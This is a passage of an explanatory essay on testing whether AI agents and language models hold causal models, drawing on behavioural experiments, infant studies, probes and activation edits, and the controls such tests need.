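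The result also depends on goals that refer to the true states, because an agent whose goals referred only to what it can observe could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The theorem is therefore better evidence about what an agent needs to know to bet well than to act well.

### How many questions a tester must ask

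The methods become impractical as environments grow. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and each needs its own series of goals. The 2024 proof recovers each variable's mechanism by setting the others to every combination of values. This takes up to 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 switching points with 10 binary variables, and up to about 16 billion with 30.

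A tester who already knows some of the graph can skip many of these combinations, but *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) leaves practical algorithms for larger problems to future work.

The theorems also assume the agent is competent across a huge range of goals or changes. The 2024 theorem includes drastic changes, such as forcing every variable at once. An agent may handle every condition it is likely to meet and still fail under some of these. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal part of the causal model, but their theorems don't establish how much.

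The tester also has to tell the agent what has changed, because the agent may not be able to work it out. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that comes up heads 75% of the time after being altered. The alteration might turn half the tails into heads, or it might turn all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. Someone who sees only the new frequency of heads can't tell which.

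Richens and Everitt reply that telling the agent about a change makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs for known changes is also needed for unknown ones. This is a good defence of the theorem, but in practice the agent must be able to understand a description of the change, which many trained networks can't do.

### Does the agent have the model?

The theorems establish something more limited than the two titles suggest by saying that agents "learn" or "contain" models. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that one could work out from the policy anything one could work out from the model. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model. It does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

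One objection is that a policy may contain information in a form the agent cannot use. An astronomer could estimate the length of the lunar month from a long tide table, although the table contains no model of the moon. An agent could have a memorised answer for every value of q, with and without the tone. The tester would calculate 0.2 from those answers, even though the agent neither represented that number nor used it to compute anything.

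The objection is stronger if the agent can retrain after each change. The 2024 theorem requires only a suitable policy for each environment and doesn't specify where the policy comes from. Richens and Everitt even describe a doctor who adjusts prescriptions for pain relief by trial and error after a treatment has removed one of the patients' hidden diseases.

A simple learner could keep a running average of the reward for each guess about food. If the tester puts it into each changed environment and waits until its guesses settle, it will switch at about q = 0.375, and forcing the tone will make no difference. The tester can reconstruct the correct model from these choices, although the learner has no information about the tone or the light. The information comes from the changed environments, and the tester combines it.

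Richens and Everitt avoid this problem by limiting their conclusion to agents that adapt without retraining, using only what they already know and a description of the change. An experimenter can enforce this as in the common-cause test, by freezing the weights and counting only first choices. The agent could still have memorised the answers during training, but this becomes less plausible as the number of possible changes grows.

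Richens and colleagues also distinguish their theorems from older ones in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, which show that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had certain beliefs and desires. Those beliefs can be false, and it may even be possible to assign beliefs to an agent that acts at random. The newer theorems assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the recovered model must be close to the truth. They show what information a successful agent must have acquired, whatever form it takes.

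This is less helpful for testing an agent whose competence is in doubt. The agent guided by correlations in the table above would fail in some environments, so the theorems don't apply to it, although its switching points clearly reveal its mistake. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent is consistent instead of successful, meaning that it acts almost as well as possible according to its own model, whether or not that model is right. The same procedure then recovers the model, but only because the tester has assumed that the agent has one. Ceriscioli also lists finding out what imperfect agents believe about causes as an aim for future work.

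### Checking the model against new choices

A tester can partly check whether an agent has a consistent model by reconstructing the model from some of the agent's choices and using it to predict others. In the food example, the choices of the agent guided by consequences imply that the probability of food is 1 when the light is forced on and 0 when it is forced off. If the tester forces the light on in a quarter of trials and off in the rest, the model gives a probability of 0.25, so the agent should switch at q = 1/3. An agent that had memorised separate answers for "light on" and "light off" would have no reason to switch there.

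As in the earlier tests, the experimenter should keep such combinations out of training and give a language model agent an invented device. The instructions should not state the device's probabilities, or the agent could calculate the switching point without learning anything from experience.

If the predictions hold across many new combinations, the agent probably has a general way of combining what it has learned about the device, rather than a list of memorised answers. Determining whether this involves a separate internal model requires evidence from inside the network.

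## What choices can and cannot show about the inside of an agent

When an agent passes a causal test, we might conclude that its choices fit a causal model, meaning that someone who assumed the model could predict them. We might go further and conclude that the agent's internal state carries the information in that model. In the common-cause test, something inside the agent would then vary with the probability that the light came on. Or we might conclude that this internal difference causes the choice, so that altering it would change whether the agent looks for food.

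An agent's choices may fit a model, its internal state may contain the information in that model, and it may use that information to choose. Each of these claims needs different evidence. The theorems on recovering models from policies concern only the first claim. Finding the information in the agent's internal state doesn't show that the agent uses it, because the state can carry information that has no effect on what the agent does.

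### A lookup table and a planner

Suppose two robots have to reach a charger in a room of 25 squares. One, a planner, uses a map to work out where each series of moves would take it. The other has a table that lists one move for each of the 24 other squares. If somebody fills in the table by copying the planner's moves, the two robots behave identically from every square, and an experimenter cannot learn which is which however many times the test is repeated.

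Now the experimenter puts a crate on one square, where both robots can see it. The planner marks the square on its map and goes round. The table has no entries for rooms with crates, so the other robot drives into the crate whenever it is in the way. Somebody could add the missing entries, but the table would grow quickly:

| Crates in the room | Situations the table must cover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24 |
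| 1 | 552 |
| 2 | 6,072 |
| 3 | 42,504 |

A large enough lookup table can pass any finite test, so an agent's choices alone can never rule one out. But the table's entries need a source. If a robot has trained only in rooms with one crate and also copes in rooms with three, it cannot have memorised the rooms with three.

The robot may still not be a planner. It might follow the rule "head for the charger and step sideways round anything in the way", which works with most single crates but fails when three crates form a dead end. Testing new kinds of shift therefore reveals more about how the robot works than adding examples of an old kind, provided that the experimenter chooses them to distinguish planning from a particular alternative. Two agents that would respond identically to every possible input are behaviourally equivalent, so their choices cannot distinguish them, however different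 they are inside.

### Changing the agent's situation

An experimenter can find out which cue drives an agent's choices without looking inside it. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) put trained agents into a simulator that can rewind an episode, change one thing and let the agent continue. They describe the agent's behaviour with a small causal model, whose variables include the type of floor and the side the agent chose, and estimate the model's probabilities from about 1,000 simulated runs. This experimenter's model of the agent is different from any model the agent may have of its world.

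In one experiment, an agent walks up a T-shaped maze to collect a pill at one of the two ends. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the standard mazes each floor always goes with the same side. Agent A trained only in these mazes, while agent B trained with all four combinations of floor and side. The experimenters then moved the pill or changed the floor independently of each other:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
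|---|---|---|
| Standard maze: goes to the pill | 99% | Over 99% |
| Pill placed at random: goes to the pill | 50% | Over 99% |
| Floor chosen at random: goes to the side that usually goes with that floor | 99% | 51% |

Both agents look equally competent in the standard maze, but agent A is following the floor. The 50% comes from the same kind of calculation as in the invented town:

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor) ≈ 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

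where the sum runs over the two floors. Moving the pill showed that agent A was not following it, but not what it was following instead. The experimenters had to suspect the floor before they could test it. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right hypothesis takes ingenuity and a lot of work, and that the floor was unusually easy to spot.

Another experiment tests memory. A grass or sand tile at the start of a wide corridor indicates which way to turn at the far end, and the agent can see only the squares next to it. One agent has an internal memory and the other has none, yet both turn correctly at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory walks along the wall on the side where it will need to turn, so its position stores the information.

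To expose this, the experimenters pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. The agent with memory still turned the correct way over 99% of the time. The other agent turned correctly 11% of the time after one kind of tile and 0.4% of the time after the other.

Once the tile is out of sight and the push has made the agent's position misleading, its internal state is the only possible source of information about which way to turn. A correct turn therefore shows that the state contains that information and that the choice depends on it, but not what form the information takes. The same reasoning applies to Dasgupta and colleagues' agents, which had to choose after the results of their interventions were no longer visible.

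Déletang and colleagues also trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room. The agent succeeded 97% of the time under those conditions but only 23% of the time when they moved the reward to the north, so its high average on familiar cases did not reveal how narrow its policy was.

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, applied a similar method to language models. Each prompt described an event and included a record, such as a reason or a veto, that determined which of six actions was correct. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max were always right when they saw either the whole prompt or only the decisive record. Without the record, they were right at most 21% of the time. When Jia substituted a record from a different event, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 96% of the time. These results show that the record controlled the choice.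 But the record also contained a code for the action, so a model could succeed by copying the code, and Jia makes no claim about the mechanism inside the models.

### A robot that behaves like an infant

Another way to test an interpretation is to build an agent without the supposed knowledge and see whether it behaves the same way. In the mobile task, a ribbon connects one of an infant's limbs to a mobile above the crib. Infants of five or six months soon move the connected limb more than the others. Psychologists took this kind of behaviour as evidence of a sense of agency, which includes representing one's own action as the cause of an effect.

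Zaadnoordijk and colleagues simulated the task with a "babybot" that has no such representation (*Can infants' sense of agency be found in their behavior?*, 2018). *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The babybot has four limbs, each with three positions, and can move a limb up or down or hold it still. It repeats movements that set off the mobile, but cannot predict what a movement will do.

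Repeating whatever comes with an effect is enough to make the babybot favour the connected limb. Suppose each limb moves in a tenth of the time steps. The mobile moves every time the connected limb does, but when another limb moves, the mobile moves only a tenth of the time, by chance. The connected limb's movements are therefore strengthened much faster than the others. The babybot's learning followed a time course fairly close to that of infants.

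The simulation shows that moving the connected limb more is not enough to establish that infants have causal knowledge, though they may still have it. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues suggest looking instead at what happens when the experimenter disconnects the mobile. Infants sometimes briefly move the limb even more, which psychologists call an extinction burst, but the babybot does not. An infant that expected the mobile to move might be checking whether the connection still worked.

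Later studies only partly support this idea. *From movement to action* (van Pelt, Hunnius and colleagues, 2020) recorded brain activity in infants aged three to four and a half months. When the effect stopped, some infants' brains showed a response typical of a violated expectation, and these infants also had a stronger burst of movement in the relevant limb. The movements alone could not establish that the burst reflected surprise at the missing effect, but the brain recordings support that interpretation.

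But the burst does not appear reliably. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 infants vocalised more and more while a toy monkey imitated their sounds, but showed no statistically significant burst after the experimenter switched it off. Spisak and colleagues also note that studies find the burst inconsistently. In their simulation, the burst sometimes appears in a small network that predicts the effects of its movements and favours movements whose effects differ from its predictions. A burst is therefore better evidence that an agent makes predictions than that it has a causal graph.

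### Why failure is ambiguous too

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a subject is able to do, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Take an agent that keeps checking for food after making the tone itself. It may lack causal knowledge, but there are other possible reasons:

- **Perception:** it may not distinguish the tone from the other sound.
- **Memory:** it may have lost track of whether it pressed the lever.
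- **Motivation:** the penalty for checking may be too small to affect what it learns.
- **Instructions:** a language model told to look for food after tones may simply be obeying.

A control task that requires the same abilities but leaves out the causal question can test some of these explanations. For example, the experimenter could reward the agent for choosing one door after a tone it made and another door after a tone it only heard. An agent that cannot learn this is bound to fail the common-cause test, whatever it knows about causes.

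How the experimenter scores the control task also matters. In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) gave the language model LaMDA written versions of experiments done with children. A model that failed a control question got zero for that test. This scoring treats a failure to follow the scenario as a failure to reason about it, so the two are better reported separately. LaMDA's average of 1.34 out of 5 for causal reasoning may therefore underestimate how well it could reason about scenarios it had followed.

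In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, the whole grid it had to cross, which reduced the demands on memory. The agent made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls, although its goal was the same. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the agent's behaviour did not depend on one particular layout.

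Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The agent may not have worked out that the key was useless. But the prompt also explained what keys were for, and the agent may have taken that as a hint to collect them. A prompt that never mentioned keys would help to separate these explanations.

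### Tests that a language model may have read about

A language model can pass a classic test because its training data described the test. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, found that some models cited the researchers' own papers on blicket detectors as the source of their answers. The researchers also point out that companies adjust models using human ratings of the models' answers, which may remove the most obvious mistakes without changing their cause.

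In pilot tests, LaMDA also cited earlier papers, so Kosoy and colleagues changed the names, objects and colours in each experiment and called the blickets "zerpdas". With these changes, LaMDA averaged about 1 out of 5 or less on each version of the detector task, and it once identified the zerpda as a bright blue wig. These scores are weak evidence about current models, but models can still learn the tests from descriptions online.

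Changing the names in a test also does little to disguise it, because a model may still recognise a story in which somebody puts objects on a machine and the machine lights up. If the model fails the renamed version, the unfamiliar words may have confused it, so the control questions should use the same words.

Changing the correct answer is more informative. In another LaMDA experiment, the model scored 3.42 when a machine worked by one gear pushing another, but 2.02 when the machine needed both gears to push against each other, a less usual arrangement. Children in the original study accepted either arrangement if the evidence supported it. LaMDA's lower score on the second machine suggests that it relied partly on which causal relationships are common in text, though the unusual arrangement was also more complicated.

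Experimenters can check whether a model has only memorised the published backward-blocking result by keeping the story the same and changing only how common blickets are. This changes which answer about B is more likely, but a model that has only memorised the result will give the same answer in both cases.

### Looking inside the same agent

With a neural network, researchers can also examine the internal activity that precedes a choice. A probe is a simple classifier trained separately to predict a piece of information from this activity. If it succeeds, the activity carries the information. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the choice changes.

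Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave eight language models yes-or-no questions in which the evidence contradicted common sense, for example by implying that smoking prevents lung cancer. The models answered between 35% and 53% of the questions correctly, but at least 97% of the time a probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported. On their own, the wrong answers would have suggested that the models had not taken in the evidence.

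The attempts to change the answers are harder to interpret. In one model, removing the direction in the activity that tracked the answer nearly eliminated the difference between its responses to pairs of opposite questions, while removing a random direction did not. But pushing the activity along that direction did not reliably change the answers. Ding and Zhang then took 42 questions that the model had got wrong and corrected 57% of the answers by replacing its internal state with one from a similar question that agreed with common sense. However, they made the replacement near the end of the network, so they may have transplanted the other question's answer rather than any causal reasoning.

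In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a small transformer that learned to predict the effects of interventions from observational evidence. In some unfamiliar worlds with confounders, its answers followed the correlation, even though a probe could read the causal structure from its activity. In 48 such worlds, Xun replaced the activity at the words that presented the evidence. On average, this changed the answers 89% as much as blanking out the evidence did.

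The replacement shows where the misleading correlation enters the answer. It is weaker evidence that the causal structure then determines the answer, because the comparison is with a network whose evidence has been removed. A simpler edit, which pushed the activity in a single direction, worked much less well. It lowered the measured bias towards the correlation from 0.38 to 0.26, where zero is ideal. Xun had set a target of 0.08 before collecting the data.

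Internal structure can also have almost no effect on the answers. Xun (2026), in *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, trained transformers to sort causal questions into internal slots by the type of evidence they required. The slots organised how information moved through the network, but their codes changed its numerical answers by no more than about 0.000003. Someone who had found only the slots might have concluded that the network used them to work out its answers.

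The clearest positive result comes from *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, which examined 45 networks trained to predict a common cause and its two effects. The networks' predictions on unfamiliar cases suggested that they had learned a general method. The researchers then found a direction in the networks' activity that indicated which value of the cause the evidence favoured, and shifted the activity along that direction.

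Suppose each effect matches the cause with probability 0.8, and the push makes the network predict a positive cause with probability 0.8. If this direction represents a belief about the cause, the prediction for an effect that the network has not yet seen should also change:

P(effect positive) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The networks' predictions moved together, closely following this rule. A network that had memorised separate predictions for the cause and the effect would not be expected to link them in this way. The internal measurements also helped to explain the larger errors on unfamiliar cases. The networks identified which value the two effects supported, but gave too little extra weight to the effects' agreement.

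Even this does not show that the networks represented the common cause as a cause. The same sequences could come from a chain in which one supposed effect causes the supposed common cause, which then causes the other effect. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these possibilities with their data. If a network has only learned to predict observations, looking inside it cannot reveal causal knowledge that can only be acquired through interventions.

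Internal evidence can also help researchers interpret mistakes. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, including approximate positions for the agent and its goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that looks wrong on the real grid may therefore be sensible given the goal's position on the internal map, in which case the error is in the map rather than the planning. But recovering a map from the activity does not show that the map drives the moves. To test that, researchers would have to shift the goal on the internal map and see whether the agent changed direction.

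### Controls for a positive result

An experimenter should try a test on agents with known strategies before using it on an agent whose knowledge is unknown. The two agents in the T-shaped maze were useful for this because the training of one had encouraged it to follow the floor. For the common-cause test, the experimenter could build one agent that calculates the effects of its actions and another that responds only to correlations. If both pass, the test can't tell them apart and needs to change. A babybot that only repeats rewarded actions would be a useful third comparison.

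Tests inside the network need their own controls. A probe should do much better than the same kind of probe trained on shuffled labels, whose score shows how much such a probe can learn by memorising examples. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) recommends comparing each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. An edit should also leave unrelated information intact, because a large enough disturbance will change almost any choice.

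The common-cause test could combine these controls. Suppose a probe has found a direction in the agent's activity that seems to represent how likely it is that the light came on. With the probabilities and penalty suggested earlier, an agent that uses this information should behave as follows:

| Edit to the activity | After hearing the tone | After making the tone | After the sound that directly causes food |
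|---|---|---|---|
| None | Check for food | Don't check | Check for food |
| Make the light seem unlikely | Don't check | Don't check | Check for food |
| Make the light seem certain | Check for food | Check for food | Check for food |
| Random edit of the same size | Check for food | Don't check | Check for food |

An agent with a fixed habit of not checking after it makes the tone would match the first row, but making the light seem certain would not change its choice. The last column guards against edits that only change how likely the agent is to check in general. If the edits have no effect, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may use the information in a form that the edits missed.
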